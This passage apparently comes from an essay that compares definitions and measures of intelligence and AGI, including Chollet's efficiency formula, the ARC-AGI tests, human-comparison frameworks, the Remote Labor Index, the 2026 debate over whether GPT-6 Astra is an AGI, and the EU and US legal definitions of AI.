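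One agent *can* be better than another in every environment on a short list. If the new version of the footbridge device designs better footbridges, road bridges and timetables than the old version, it is better on that list however we weight the three tasks, but this ranking still depends on which tasks someone chose to include.

### Skill is not intelligence

In *On the Measure of Intelligence*, François Chollet (2019) thinks that somebody should choose the list and fill it with tasks that matter to people. He argues that human minds are specialised, just as human bodies are. A very fit person can run, swim and climb, but would die on Venus. People are very good at finding the shortest round trip through a few points on a map, but at finding the longest one they do worse than one of the simplest rules a computer could follow. So Chollet sees no point in looking for a universal scale. His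 formula contains no person's score, but people supply the tasks and decide how much each one is worth.

His main claim is that skill is different from intelligence. Developers can buy as much skill as they like at a known task, either by building in knowledge or by adding training data. For Chollet, intelligence is how efficiently a system turns what it already knows and what it experiences into new skills. In simplified form, a system's score on one task is:

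value of the task × skill × generalisation difficulty ÷ (priors + experience)

We then average this over all the tasks. "Priors" are the knowledge built into the system before it is given the task, measured as a share of what a solution requires. "Experience" is the useful new information the system receives while learning, measured on the same scale. "Generalisation difficulty" is the share of the solution the system still has to find, given its priors and the simplest rule that fits its training cases.

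Suppose two devices learn to design road bridges, both reach a skill of 0.9, and we set the value of the task at 1. The first device's makers built in 60 per cent of what it needed, training supplied 30 per cent, and it found the last 10 per cent by itself. Its score is 0.9 × 0.1 ÷ (0.6 + 0.3) = 0.1. The second device started with 10 per cent, got 30 per cent from training, and found 60 per cent by itself. Its score is 0.9 × 0.6 ÷ (0.1 + 0.3) = 1.35. By this measure, the second device is 13.5 times as intelligent as the first, although both design bridges equally well.

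The calculator scores almost nothing because its makers built in everything it can do. The footbridge device may also score very little. Chollet distinguishes a learning system from the "skill program" it produces, and says that only the learning system is intelligent. If the maker trained the device and then fixed its abilities before sale, the council has bought a skill program, and any intelligence was in the process that trained it. But if the device can still learn to handle new kinds of problems after the sale, it can have a score of its own.

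A machine that designs excellent bridges scores poorly on this measure, which suggests that the council shouldn't use it to decide whether to trust such a machine. The measure would be more useful for predicting how the machine will cope with a kind of bridge it wasn't trained on.

Nobody can calculate Chollet's formula exactly either, because it measures priors, experience and difficulty by the lengths of shortest programs. Chen adds that children learn faster than adults, so by this measure people would become less intelligent as they grew up. He also imagines two students, one of whom learns faster up to 90 per cent mastery of a subject, while the other learns faster after that. Chollet fixes the level of skill before comparing learners, but a different level could produce a different winner. He wanted a definition that would help researchers to build tests, and didn't claim that it was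 the one true definition.

### The ARC-AGI tests

Chollet built the first test, ARC-AGI-1. In each puzzle, the test-taker sees a few pairs of coloured grids, works out the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second, and applies it to a new grid. Every puzzle is different, so memorising old answers doesn't help. The puzzles also avoid words and facts, and rely only on knowledge that people are probably born with, for example that objects don't suddenly vanish and that some things pursue goals. Chollet designed them this way to keep both priors and experience small and about equal for everyone.

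Progress was slow at first. According to the ARC Prize Foundation's *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), the winner of a 2020 competition solved about 20 per cent of the hidden puzzles by brute-force search through combinations of hand-written steps. By 2024 the best competition entry had reached 53.5 per cent by training further during the test itself. OpenAI's o1 and o3 then made a breakthrough by reasoning at length before answering. ARC-AGI-2, released in March 2025, uses the same kind of grids, but its rules take more steps to work out. People need about 30 seconds for an average puzzle in the first version and about five minutes in the second.

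The Foundation believes that AI models later did well on both versions partly because they had trained on huge numbers of similar puzzles, whether or not their makers intended it. Its example is Google's Gemini 3, which received the grids as plain numbers in a prompt that mentioned neither the test nor its colours. In its reasoning, the model still called 3 "green" and 6 "magenta", the colours the test uses for those numbers. In Chollet's terms, the model had more priors than the test assumed, so the same skill was weaker evidence of intelligence.

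ARC-AGI-3 replaces the puzzles with small games. *ARC Prize 2025* (2026) describes this as a move from static to interactive reasoning. The player sees a 64-by-64 grid and can press a few buttons or click on a cell. Nobody explains what the buttons do or how to win, so the player has to explore, guess the goal and plan.

Efficiency here means using few actions. To set a standard, the Foundation has ten members of the public try each game. For each level, it ranks those who completed it by how few actions they took and uses the person in the middle, such as the third of five. The AI's score for the level is:

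(the person's number of actions ÷ the AI's number of actions)²

An AI that takes 20 actions where the person took 10 scores 25 per cent, and one that takes 100 scores 1 per cent. Later levels count for more, and a small cap prevents one lucky short cut from distorting the result. So the test compares AI with people, though Chollet's definition doesn't require this.

Only moves in the game count as actions, so a model could calculate for hours before each move without losing a point. The choice of what to count matters a great deal, since *The ARC of Progress towards AGI* (2026), a survey of work on the tests, found that systems with similar accuracy differed more than a thousandfold in efficiency.

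When the third version came out in March 2026, well before models such as GPT-6 Astra, the best model scored 0.5 per cent. The Foundation contrasts this with people, who can solve 100 per cent of the games. But the 100 per cent figure means that at least two of the ten people who tried each game completed it, so a typical person might fail at some of them.

The Foundation also had to decide what counts as part of the system being tested. In a variant of one game, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 scored 0 per cent by itself and 97.1 per cent with a harness that researchers had built for a few of the games. In another game it scored 0 per cent both with and without the harness. The harness contained human ideas about particular games, so the official ranking doesn't allow harnesses. The ranking also leaves out the 25 public games, which designers can study in advance.

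*Transforming Integer Grids to Spatial Intuition* (2026) lists scores of up to 100 on the public games for systems with harnesses, while its own system scored 16.53 on the hidden competition games. The hidden games are harder, and competition entries get one graphics processor, nine hours and no internet connection, so the difference isn't only due to preparation.

*Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) warns that the ARC tests may measure an aptitude for one class of puzzle instead of general intelligence. The designers of the third version tried to make the games differ. They treated two games as too similar if one program could solve both while being at most half as long as two separate programs. But all the games are still silent and played on a coloured grid. A device that could design any bridge from a spoken request might fail every game, because it relies on the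 engineer to say what she wants. A low score would then show that the device is poor at finding a goal, which she never asks it to do.

### Imitation and prediction

In *On the Definition of Intelligence*, Ng (2025) tries to define intelligence without referring to goals or learning. Ng calls it the ability to produce more examples of a concept after being given some. Judges score the original examples and the new ones. The system counts as intelligent with respect to that concept if, for every judge, the gap between the scores for the two sets is within a chosen tolerance.

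For example, Maria could show the device 50 designs for sound footbridges and ask for 50 more. Each engineer on a panel then marks all the drawings as sound or unsound. Suppose the engineer who sees the biggest difference between the two sets passes 96 per cent of the originals and 92 per cent of the device's designs. The gap is 4 percentage points, so with a tolerance of 5, the device is intelligent at designing footbridges.

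The footbridge device scores much higher under this definition than under Chollet's, because Ng requires no learning. A program that only solves calculus problems counts as highly intelligent at calculus, so the thought-driven calculator must count as highly intelligent at arithmetic. Even a system that relies on memory can qualify. Ng uses "more general intelligence" to mean success with more concepts.

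The weakness is that the result depends on who chooses the concept and the judges. If the judges are passers-by and the concept is "drawings that look like footbridges", the device could pass by drawing bridges that would collapse. Ng admits that judges can't verify performance beyond their own ability to tell good examples from bad ones. So the definition works worst for a machine that is better than all its judges, which is where a measure independent of people would be most useful.

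Chen prefers to define intelligence as the ability "to predict the future accurately and to benefit from that prediction". He included the benefit because a definition based on accurate prediction alone would count a weather forecasting system as intelligent. It would also fail to distinguish a man who foresees rain and takes an umbrella from one who foresees rain and gets wet.

But people can disagree about what counts as a benefit. Chen gives the example of an animal that licks its wound. Whether someone calls this intelligent will depend on whether they think licking helps the wound to heal or causes infection. Chen accepts this because, he says, the ordinary idea of intelligence also depends partly on beliefs and desires.

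The footbridge device is a harder case for Chen's definition. It may predict very accurately how a deck will bend under a crowd, but the town benefits from the bridge, not the device. Chen allows an intelligent act to benefit someone else, as when a parent works hard for a family, but he also says that an intelligent subject must be motivated to gain something. If the device has no wishes of its own, his definition doesn't settle whether it is intelligent or only makes predictions, as a weather forecast does.

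### Where the engineer's thought belongs

To apply any of these measures to a computer that answers thoughts, we have to decide how to classify the thought. In Legg and Hutter's framework, it belongs to the environment. The engineer's request reaches the device as an observation, and her verdict on the design is the reward. This weakens Paul's complaint that the device only pursues goals she gives it, because every agent in the framework gets its rewards from outside. Legg and Hutter considered it more accurate to separate the source of rewards from the rest of the environment, but they wouldn't let the agent control that source, because a perfect agent would then give itself the maximum reward forever.

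The system boundary still matters because it determines what the environment sends the agent: raw brain signals if the decoder is part of the agent, or a sentence if it isn't. A program that describes both the engineer's brain signals and her river would have to be longer, so success with raw signals would carry less weight, even though it is harder to achieve.

Chollet's definition gives different answers depending on what the thought contains and when the device receives it:

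- If she thinks "a footbridge, forty metres, no pier", she has only stated the task.
- If she thinks "try a truss, and make it deeper in the middle" while the device is working, she has given it useful new information. This counts as experience and lowers its score for the same result.
- If the maker trained the device on the recorded thoughts of a thousand engineers before selling it, what it learned from them counts as built-in knowledge. This also lowers its score.

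Paul might prefer to measure the engineer and the device as one system. Then everything she learned at university counts as built-in knowledge. The pair may design better bridges than the device alone but still get a lower score for intelligence, because the pair starts with so much more knowledge.

Under Ng's definition, the thought specifies which concept the device should imitate, and the engineer may also be one of the judges. If the device can read her reactions as well as her request, it could learn to draw what pleases her, so someone else should judge the results. Chen treats the thought as a stimulus that triggers a prediction. He distinguishes these prompted predictions from those a mind makes unprompted, and thinks present AI systems produce mainly the prompted kind.

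Maria can test how much the thought contributes by giving the device two requests for the same difficult site. The first contains only the conditions the bridge must meet, and the second adds all the engineer's suggestions. If only the second produces a sound bridge, the engineer did part of the solving, and Maria should judge the device by its answer to the first.

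## Choose a measure that compares machines with people

The council may care more about whether the footbridge device can do an engineer's job than about how clever it is. To find out, Maria has to decide which parts of the job count and which engineers the device must match, since a student and the best designer in the country would set very different standards. Anyone who defines AGI by comparing machines with people has to make the same two decisions for mental work in general.

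The term "AGI" has had more than one meaning from the beginning. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues, 2026) traces it to a 1997 paper by Mark Gubrud, who meant systems that rival the human brain and can take over almost any operation that needs human intelligence. Shane Legg, who didn't know of Gubrud's paper, suggested the term in 2001 for a book about machines that can, among other things, learn to solve problems that are new to them.

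Researchers now compare machines with people in three main ways. They give machines the kinds of mental tests psychologists give people, grade machines against skilled adults, or see whether machines can do paid work.

### Ten mental abilities

Hendrycks, Song and colleagues (2025), in *A Definition of AGI*, define AGI as an AI whose mental abilities are at least as broad and as strong as those of a well-educated adult. They start from the Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, which sorts human mental abilities into groups on the basis of a century of test results. From it they take ten broad abilities, each worth up to 10 per cent, and a machine that gets 100 per cent is an AGI. They gave these scores to two OpenAI models:

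| Ability | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | 4 | 10 |
| Reasoning about new problems | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | 2 | 4 |
| Storing long-term memories | 0 | 0 |
| Retrieving long-term memories | 4 | 4 |
| Visual processing | 0 | 4 |
| Auditory processing | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | 3 | 3 |
| Total | 27 | 57 |

Neither model is current, and the website of Hendrycks and colleagues lists scores only for these two.

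The test lists tasks and lets the grader choose the questions. A grader might ask the machine what happens to a glass bottle dropped on concrete, or tell it a story and later check whether it remembers the gist. Because the questions vary, it is hard for a company to train a model on the answers, but two careful graders may give the same model different scores.

The total can mislead, because strength in one ability makes up for weakness in another. Reynolds (2025), in *From Checklists to Clusters*, imagines an AI that scores 90 per cent on speed and nothing on storing memories. Its speed still earns it 9 points towards AGI, though it can't retain anything from one session to the next. *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI* (2025) describes the total as the arithmetic mean of the ten abilities. A stricter method would multiply the ten scores and take the tenth root, so that a zero in any ability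 would make the total zero. GPT-4 and GPT-5 would then both score zero, and we would miss all the progress between them.

Hendrycks and colleagues concede that a machine could reach 90 per cent with no long-term memory, and they say it would suffer from a kind of amnesia. They recommend publishing all ten scores along with the total. That is good advice for the council too, since a device that designs only footbridges would get a very low total however well it designed them.

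They also warn of "capability contortions", in which one of a machine's abilities masks its lack of another. A model that can't store memories may reread an entire project every time someone asks about it, and one that can't reliably recall facts may search the web. Hendrycks and colleagues say these workarounds create an illusion of generality.

Burnell and colleagues, working at Google DeepMind, draw the system boundary differently. They would test the whole system with its built-in tools, because that is what people use and because outsiders often can't separate the parts. They admit that this is odd, as if a person became more intelligent by picking up a calculator. Tools can also invalidate a test of memory, for example if the machine looks up historical dates on the internet. To make the comparison fair, they would give the people the same tools.

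Their own test also has ten parts, but the list is different and includes attention, social cognition and metacognition, which means knowing about and controlling one's own thinking. They would give the same tasks to a machine and to a representative sample of adults who have at least finished secondary school. They would then report what percentage of the people the machine beats on each part, without combining the results into a total score. A machine that scores below the human median on any part has a significant weakness. If it scores above the median on all ten, it would probably do well in many real situations.

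If the ten abilities were independent, only one person in 1,024 (0.5¹⁰) would beat the median on all of them. People who are good at one tend to be good at others, so the true share must be larger, but most of the sample would still fail. A machine that passed would beat the median on more abilities than a typical person does.

Nobody has yet published such a profile for a real system. Burnell and colleagues illustrate the method with three hypothetical systems, and say that good tests are scarce for learning, attention, metacognition and social cognition. They add that mental tests can't replace trying a system on its actual job, so Maria would still have to test the device on bridges.

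### Grades of performance

Burnell's framework follows an earlier one from the same company. In *Levels of AGI*, the 2023 framework that left out physical tasks, Meredith Morris and colleagues grade a machine by how it compares with adults who have the relevant skill. For example, they would compare its English writing only with that of people fluent in English. The grades are:

- Emerging: equal to an unskilled person or somewhat better
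- Competent: at least the 50th percentile of skilled adults
- Expert: at least the 90th percentile
- Virtuoso: at least the 99th percentile
- Superhuman: better than everyone

Each grade has a narrow and a general version. Atoosa Kasirzadeh and Iason Gabriel, in *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance* (2025), give AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go-playing program, as an example of Virtuoso Narrow AI. The footbridge device might be Expert Narrow AI. A Competent AGI has to reach the 50th percentile on most tasks. By this standard, the systems of about 2024 were only Emerging AGI.

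A machine's rating depends heavily on what "most" means. Suppose a machine reaches the 95th percentile on six out of ten tasks and the level of an unskilled person on the other four. It is an Expert AGI if "most" means more than half, but only Emerging if it means nine out of ten. The choice of tasks matters just as much, because replacing two of the six with tasks the machine does badly would cost it the Expert rating even under the looser definition.

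In *Defining AI Agents* (2026), Kasirzadeh and Gabriel object that this scheme has many grades of skill but only two of generality. A device that designs every kind of bridge would be as "narrow" as one that designs only footbridges. They instead propose five levels of generality, based on the number and variety of tasks a system has mastered.

*Definitional alignment before capability alignment* praises Morris and colleagues for grading autonomy separately, so that a machine doesn't have to act alone to count as an AGI. But it points out that the percentiles need to be specified more exactly, and that the choice of tests and any later revision remain tied to Google DeepMind. A company that builds the models would therefore help decide when one of them reaches the next grade.

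### Paid work

OpenAI's charter defines an AGI as a highly autonomous system that can outperform people at "most economically valuable work", according to Business Standard's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra revives AGI debate as autonomy, cyber skills improve*. This definition sets no requirements for memory or reasoning. It does require autonomy, so a tool without it could not be an AGI, however good its answers.

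The best direct test of this kind is *Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, 2025), which uses 240 projects that freelancers had already completed for clients in fields such as architecture, product design, video and data analysis. Half of the projects took the freelancer more than 11.5 hours, and a few took over 100. An AI agent receives the client's brief and files, and trained evaluators compare its work with the freelancer's. The automation rate is the percentage of projects in which the agent's work is at least as good and a reasonable client would accept it.

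In October 2025 the best agent completed 2.5 per cent of the 240 projects, or six. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* reported 15.8 per cent for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 by the middle of 2026. In November 2026 Anthropic announced 41.3 per cent for Claude Fable 5.2, or 99 projects. In the company's table, Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra both score about 21 per cent.

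The automation rate measures a model together with its harness, and some of the rise up to mid-2026 came from changes to the harness. The Center for AI Safety gave the newer models a full desktop with more than 30 professional programs and up to 24 hours for each project. It also added a second agent that criticises the work as a demanding client would and sends it back for revision, which improved the results.

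The Center also tried to replace the human evaluators with an AI judge. The judge's results matched theirs on older models, but it gave OpenAI's GPT-5.5 a score of 17.9 per cent, while people gave the model 6.3 per cent. In one project, the client wanted a floor plan and realistic pictures of a redesigned bathroom. GPT-5.5 delivered an attractive picture from an image generator, but the 3D model that was supposed to be behind it was crude and misshapen. A judge has to open the 3D model to notice this. Maria should likewise have somebody open the footbridge device's load calculations, since attractive drawings would be easy to produce without them.

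Even a rate above 50 per cent would not meet OpenAI's definition. The index leaves out physical work and projects that involve dealing with other people, and it counts a draw as a success, whereas the charter's definition requires AI to "outperform" humans. It also gives every project the same weight. Half the projects cost $200 or less, so an agent that completed only the cheaper half would score 50 per cent but earn at most $24,000, about 17 per cent of the roughly $144,000 total. On the other hand, the index contains a lot of design and video work, which is hard for models. Mazeika and colleagues cite another study in which models came close to human performance on common office tasks such as writing and searching the web.

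A low score also doesn't show that a machine is less capable than a person. The projects cover 23 kinds of work, each done by a specialist, and a freelancer who animates advertisements would presumably fail at most of the others. Hendrycks and colleagues therefore distinguish human-level AI from what they call Replacement AI, which does almost all tasks better and more cheaply than people. They also reject profit as a test, because the iPhone has earned billions without being intelligent. OpenAI and Microsoft reportedly considered such a test.

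In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) chose a comparison closer to one person's job. The research group Epoch AI gave six models real tasks from its own work, and none met the standard Epoch expects of an employee.

### The announcement of September 2026

OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026. Its president, Greg Brockman, told reporters that people might look back on this model as the moment AGI was created. He later said, "For me personally, I do think we're there." Three days after the release, Jensen Huang, who runs the chip maker Nvidia, posted "AGI has arrived". The AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) points out that neither man gave a definition, a test or a standard of evidence.

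Brockman came closer than Huang to a measure that compares machines with people. According to Diario TI's *¿Es GPT-6 Astra una AGI?*, he accepted that definitions differ and emphasized how a system behaves and whether it can learn and adapt. Those criteria give us things to look at, but no threshold for how much is enough. He could have used his own company's charter, but Business Standard notes that OpenAI made no formal claim to AGI in its launch materials.

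The psychologist Gary Marcus replied that Huang had offered "no evidence and no definitions". *AGI Has Arrived, But It's Just Barely Competent*, by the consultancy Forrester, criticizes Marcus's own use of definitions. Marcus co-wrote *A Definition of AGI*, but in this dispute he used a different standard, a list of ten tasks from a bet. He and the policy researcher Miles Brundage had agreed that success at eight of them would be strong evidence of generality. Forrester thinks some of the tasks require superintelligence. It is fair to ask Marcus to choose one definition in advance, as Maria asked Paul to do, but Huang's claim would still lack a definition.

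Forrester stated its criteria (learning, collaboration and building tools) and concluded that Astra was a barely competent AGI. Its analysts conceded that Astra's learning lasts only for a session, that its collaboration is unreliable, and that it needs close supervision. Someone who uses "AGI" to mean a machine that can do a job unsupervised would say the same findings show that Astra falls short.

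The AGI Society looked for Astra's results on the tests that researchers have proposed since Turing. It found direct results for some tests, only results from earlier GPT models for others, and nothing comparable for the rest. According to Diario TI, the Society concluded that the published evidence doesn't yet show that Astra is an AGI. This is weaker than concluding that Astra isn't one, because a lack of results on a test doesn't mean that Astra failed it.

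The Society also declined to credit Astra with another model's work. Within days of the two statements, OpenAI disclosed a proposed solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow. A stronger internal model had produced the proof, and Astra had put it into a form that a computer could check. The proof is evidence of what OpenAI's systems can do together, but Brockman and Huang were talking about Astra.

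The direct results are very uneven. OpenAI reports that Astra solved 97.6 per cent of the hardest problems in FrontierMath, a test of advanced mathematics, but only 41.4 per cent of the tasks in AutomationBench, a test of multi-step office procedures. Very few well-educated adults could solve any of those mathematics problems, but many could presumably learn the office procedures.

Astra was not clearly ahead of its rivals on professional tasks either. It completed 42.6 per cent of the 122 tasks in Snorkel AI's *Agents' Last Exam v1.1* and came fourth, behind models from Google, China's Moonshot and Anthropic. The differences are small, but anyone who calls Astra an AGI because of its professional work should probably call the other three AGIs too.

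### Two scores for the same model

The most striking evidence for Brockman came from ARC-AGI-3, a set of silent games in which a player has to discover the rules and the goal. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that the same model scored 62.7 per cent on these games with one harness and 99.9 per cent with another.

In the standard harness, which is the same for every company's models, Astra can write notes and carry them forward, but it loses the rest of its reasoning after each move. The other harness keeps this hidden reasoning from one request to the next and compresses it when the record gets too long.

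The two headline scores also come from different settings for how long Astra reasons. At the maximum setting, Astra still scored higher with its reasoning preserved (98.6 per cent) than in the standard harness (62.7 per cent). Across all settings, it scored at least 96.7 per cent with its reasoning preserved and between 17.5 and 62.7 per cent in the standard harness.

OpenAI had noticed the effect before Astra came out. In July, OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reported that an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, rose from 13.3 to 38.3 per cent on the public games when it could keep its reasoning and a compressed history. It also produced only a sixth as much text, because it no longer had to work out the game again every turn. Other companies' models can benefit too. Strands Agents, which makes harness software, reports that Anthropic's Claude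 Opus 5 scored 99.95 per cent in Strands Agents' harness, against 30.16 per cent on the official leaderboard.

The Next Web's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* is therefore half right. Without the harness, Astra loses more than a third of its score. But GPT-5.6 Sol, with much the same harness, reached only 38.3 per cent, on public games that are easier than the ones Astra played. Most of the difference between that score and Astra's 99.9 per cent must come from Astra itself.

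Both scores are correct, but they measure systems with different boundaries. The standard harness is better for comparing different companies' models because they all work under the same conditions. The score with preserved reasoning is a better guide to what a customer would get from a product that works this way. It is also the fairer comparison with people, because the human players kept their memories between moves. For that comparison, we should disregard a third arrangement that ARC Prize tried, in which Astra wrote its own software for each game, because the human players had no computer to program, or even a scratch pad.

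Astra needed fewer moves than the median successful player on 96 per cent of the levels when it ran at the maximum setting with its reasoning preserved. OpenAI estimates from the game records that the average human tester would score 48 per cent on the public games, so even Astra's lower score may be better than a typical person's. Astra compares less well on cost, because the 99.9 per cent run cost $18,817, enough to pay for about 1,470 human attempts at a game.

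ARC Prize defines AGI as the ability to acquire any skill a human can, as efficiently as a human can. It calls Astra a step change but doesn't claim that Astra is an AGI, because the games are closed worlds with fixed rules and definite goals. Before anyone came near a perfect score, ARC Prize had said that such a score wouldn't prove AGI, so it would be unfair to accuse it of changing its standard afterwards.

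*A Definition of AGI* describes using a large working memory in place of long-term storage as a "contortion", and the harness seems to do this when it preserves a record of one long game. To earn points for storage, Astra would have to remember next week what it learned today. Burnell and colleagues would count the harness as part of the system, but they would also test whether the system could learn and remember.

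### The case that AGI came earlier

Some researchers dated general intelligence earlier than Brockman did. Eddy Keming Chen, Mikhail Belkin, Leon Bergen and David Danks, all at the University of California San Diego, argued in *Nature* in February 2026 that language models already had it. Their article, *Does AI already have human-level intelligence?*, defines general intelligence as having enough breadth and depth of ability, with no sharp line at which "enough" begins. A machine doesn't have to avoid all mistakes, know every subject or be a genius, because generally intelligent people don't meet those standards either. Nor does it have to resemble a human being inside.

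The San Diego researchers then judge machines as we judge one another, by what they say and do. Language models hold conversations, write working programs, speak many languages, and solve olympiad mathematics and hard problems across the sciences. Nobody would doubt that a person who did all this was generally intelligent, and the researchers conclude that general intelligence is also the simplest explanation for what the models do.

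Most of their article answers objections. They argue that models do more than repeat their training data, because models can solve new problems. They say intelligence doesn't require a body, and point out that Stephen Hawking communicated almost entirely through text and synthetic speech and nobody thought less of his mind. Nor does it require a will of one's own, so a model can be intelligent even if it responds only when prompted. They acknowledge that models invent facts, but note that people also have false memories. Models also need far more examples than a child does, but they consider how someone acquired an ability a separate matter from whether that person has it.

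If they are right, the repaired argument about merging applies today, because the man who silently gives commands to Grok through his Neuralink implant is probably already connected to an AGI.

A good reply is that success on a test is weaker evidence of other abilities in a machine than in a person. When someone wins a mathematics medal, we can safely assume that she will remember tomorrow what we tell her today, because human abilities tend to occur together. GPT-5 got full marks for mathematics and none for storing memories, so we can't infer from a machine's impressive performances that it also has ordinary abilities nobody tested. The San Diego researchers can rightly answer that people with severe amnesia are still intelligent. But someone with severe amnesia couldn't hold most jobs without help, and many people who ask whether AGI has arrived want to know about jobs.

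The results on paid work support a similar reply, though the Remote Labor Index is weaker evidence here than it seems, since no individual could do all its projects. Epoch AI's test is stronger evidence because its own employees do these tasks, and they are ordinary people with ordinary gaps in their knowledge. If the best models of November 2026 still fall short of the employees' standard, the models lack something that a competent employee has, whether reliability, judgment or memory.

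The complaint about slow learning has become much weaker since February. On the ARC games, which test learning rather than existing skill, Astra needed fewer moves than most successful human players. Critics can still make the narrower complaint that it learned one kind of game and kept nothing afterwards.

The San Diego definition is close to how people ordinarily use the word "intelligent", and it is hard to find a reason to say that a machine fails it that wouldn't also exclude some people. But the definition supports few predictions. If AGI had arrived by February 2026, it arrived when the best agents were failing at more than nine in ten freelance projects. Anyone who adopts this definition therefore can't assume that AGI will be able to do most people's work when it arrives. Huang's readers may well have still assumed this when he told them AGI had arrived.

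### Verdicts on GPT-6 Astra

| Definition of AGI | Is Astra an AGI? | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Huang's | No verdict possible | He gave no definition |
| Brockman's: a system that learns and adapts | No verdict possible | Astra learns new games quickly, but he set no threshold |
| Hendrycks and colleagues: 100 per cent across ten abilities | Not shown | No published score for Astra; GPT-5 got 57 per cent, with nothing for storing memories |
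| *Levels of AGI*, Emerging grade | Yes | Models of about 2024 already qualified |
| *Levels of AGI*, Competent grade | Not shown | No ranking against skilled adults on most tasks; about 21 per cent on the Remote Labor Index |
| OpenAI's charter: outperforms humans at most valuable work | No, on present evidence | About 21 per cent on the Remote Labor Index; even Claude Fable 5.2 was below half |
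| ARC Prize: learns any human skill as efficiently as a human | Not shown | 99.9 per cent with its reasoning preserved and 62.7 per cent in the shared harness, but only on closed games |
| Forrester: learns, collaborates and builds tools | Yes, barely | Learning lasts for one session; collaboration is unreliable |
| The San Diego researchers: enough breadth and depth | Yes | Strong results in mathematics, programming, science and computer use; they thought earlier models qualified |

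## Check what laws and contracts count as AI

A legal definition of AI can cost the maker of the footbridge device a great deal of money, and under one proposed American law it could lead to prison sentences. We can find out what such a definition covers by testing each clause on particular machines, such as the headset that only does arithmetic and one with a general solver that matches a competent person on any problem.

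### The European Union's definition

The EU's AI Act regulates "AI systems", which Article 3(1) defines. The wording closely follows a definition that the OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy democracies, revised in 2023. The European Commission's *Commission Guidelines on the definition of an artificial intelligence system* (2025) divides it into seven elements:

| Element | Arithmetic headset | General solver headset |
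|---|---|---|
| Runs on a machine | Yes | Yes |
| Has some autonomy | Yes: the wearer supplies the sum, not the answer | Yes |
| May adapt after deployment | Optional | Optional |
| Has explicit or implicit objectives | Yes: to identify the digits correctly | Yes: to solve the stated problem |
| Infers how to generate outputs | The decoder does; the arithmetic doesn't | Yes |
| Produces predictions, content, recommendations or decisions | The decoder predicts digits | Yes |
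| Its outputs can influence physical or virtual environments | Probably, if only by changing a display | Yes |

Most of these elements exclude few systems. A system that waits for a person's input and then generates an answer by itself has enough autonomy, so tools qualify as easily as agents. Adaptation is optional, so a device that stopped learning before the council bought it can still be an AI system, though Chollet would call it only a skill program.

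So only the word "infers" separates AI from other software. The Commission applies it to how people build a system as well as how the system runs. The builders must have used machine learning or methods that reason from encoded expert knowledge. Software that only carries out rules written by people does not count as AI.

The arithmetic fails this test, and so does a pocket calculator. But the headset also has a decoder, which learned to recognise digits from recordings of brain activity. The Commission lists speech recognition among its examples of AI, and this decoder does a very similar job, so the headset is probably an AI system. Replacing a keyboard with an implant can therefore make a product AI in law without making its solver any more intelligent.

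The maker might avoid this result by using a simpler decoder. The Commission excludes some uses of long-established statistical methods such as logistic regression, and any system whose performance a basic statistical rule could match. Such a method might tell ten digits apart if the brain signals were clear enough.

The general solver is an AI system by any reading. It probably also contains what the Act calls a general-purpose AI model, one with "significant generality" that can competently do a wide range of tasks. This category distinguishes the two headsets much better than "AI system" does, and it doesn't require human-level performance.

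### What the Commission leaves out

SCL's *European Commission publishes draft guidelines on AI system definition* (2025), from a British society for technology lawyers, dates the first version of the guidelines to February 2025. The Commission formally adopted them in July. Several of the exclusions affect the footbridge device, depending on how it works:

- If it picks a stored drawing from a catalogue, it is doing basic data processing, like a database that filters customers by date of purchase.
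- If it tries arrangements of beams by fixed rules until one stands up, it is probably using a "classical heuristic", which is also outside the definition.
- If it uses machine learning only to speed up an ordinary physics simulation of the loads, it is outside again.
- If it learned to draw bridges from thousands of earlier designs, it is an AI system.

The Commission's example of a classical heuristic is a chess program that searches through possible moves and scores positions with a formula. Deep Blue, which beat Kasparov, worked broadly this way, so it might not count as AI in the EU. The Commission also treats many years of established use as a sign that software is only basic data processing. Officials are therefore using familiarity as evidence that software isn't AI, although Martha Pollack complained that people stop calling a solution AI once they are used to it.

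In *AI system definition guidelines fail to provide clarity* (2025), the Irish Council for Civil Liberties fairly criticises the European Commission's guidelines as unclear. The Commission lists "search and optimisation methods" among AI techniques, but a few pages later it excludes the chess program, which searches, and systems that improve optimisation. A maker whose device searches for the cheapest structurally sound bridge could use the guidelines to argue either that it is AI or that it isn't. The guidelines aren't binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can settle the question.

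The vagueness does limited harm because counting as an AI system usually has no consequences. The Commission expects the vast majority of AI systems to face no requirements under the Act. Duties depend mainly on what people use a system for and how much harm it could do.

### The American definition and the new name

An older definition in American federal law, section 9401 of title 15 of the US Code, covers a machine-based system that can make predictions, recommendations or decisions "for a given set of human-defined objectives". Congress took this from the OECD's original 2019 definition and added that such systems use inputs from machines and people to perceive their surroundings, turn what they perceive into models through automated analysis, and use the models to work out options.

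The product of 347 and 86 is hardly a prediction, a recommendation or a decision. The decoder is again harder to exclude, because it perceives brain activity through electrodes and uses a model to predict which digits the wearer means. The general solver qualifies when it recommends an arch. It is less clear whether it qualifies when its wearer asks for a poem, because Congress didn't list "content" as the EU did. A lawyer could argue that it does, since a language model writes a poem by predicting one word after another.

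The phrase "human-defined objectives" leaves a more serious gap. If a system developed a goal that nobody had given it, its maker could argue that it was no longer legally AI, just when the public most needed protection. The OECD has since changed the phrase to "explicit or implicit objectives", and the Commission includes objectives that people can only deduce from a system's behaviour.

Section 9401's definition applies only to its own chapter, which mostly concerns federal research, unless another document adopts it. CounselStack's *15 U.S.C. · Chapter 119* reproduces a January 2025 executive order that adopts it. Reusing the definition keeps the government's definitions consistent, but it also copies any gap into each new document.

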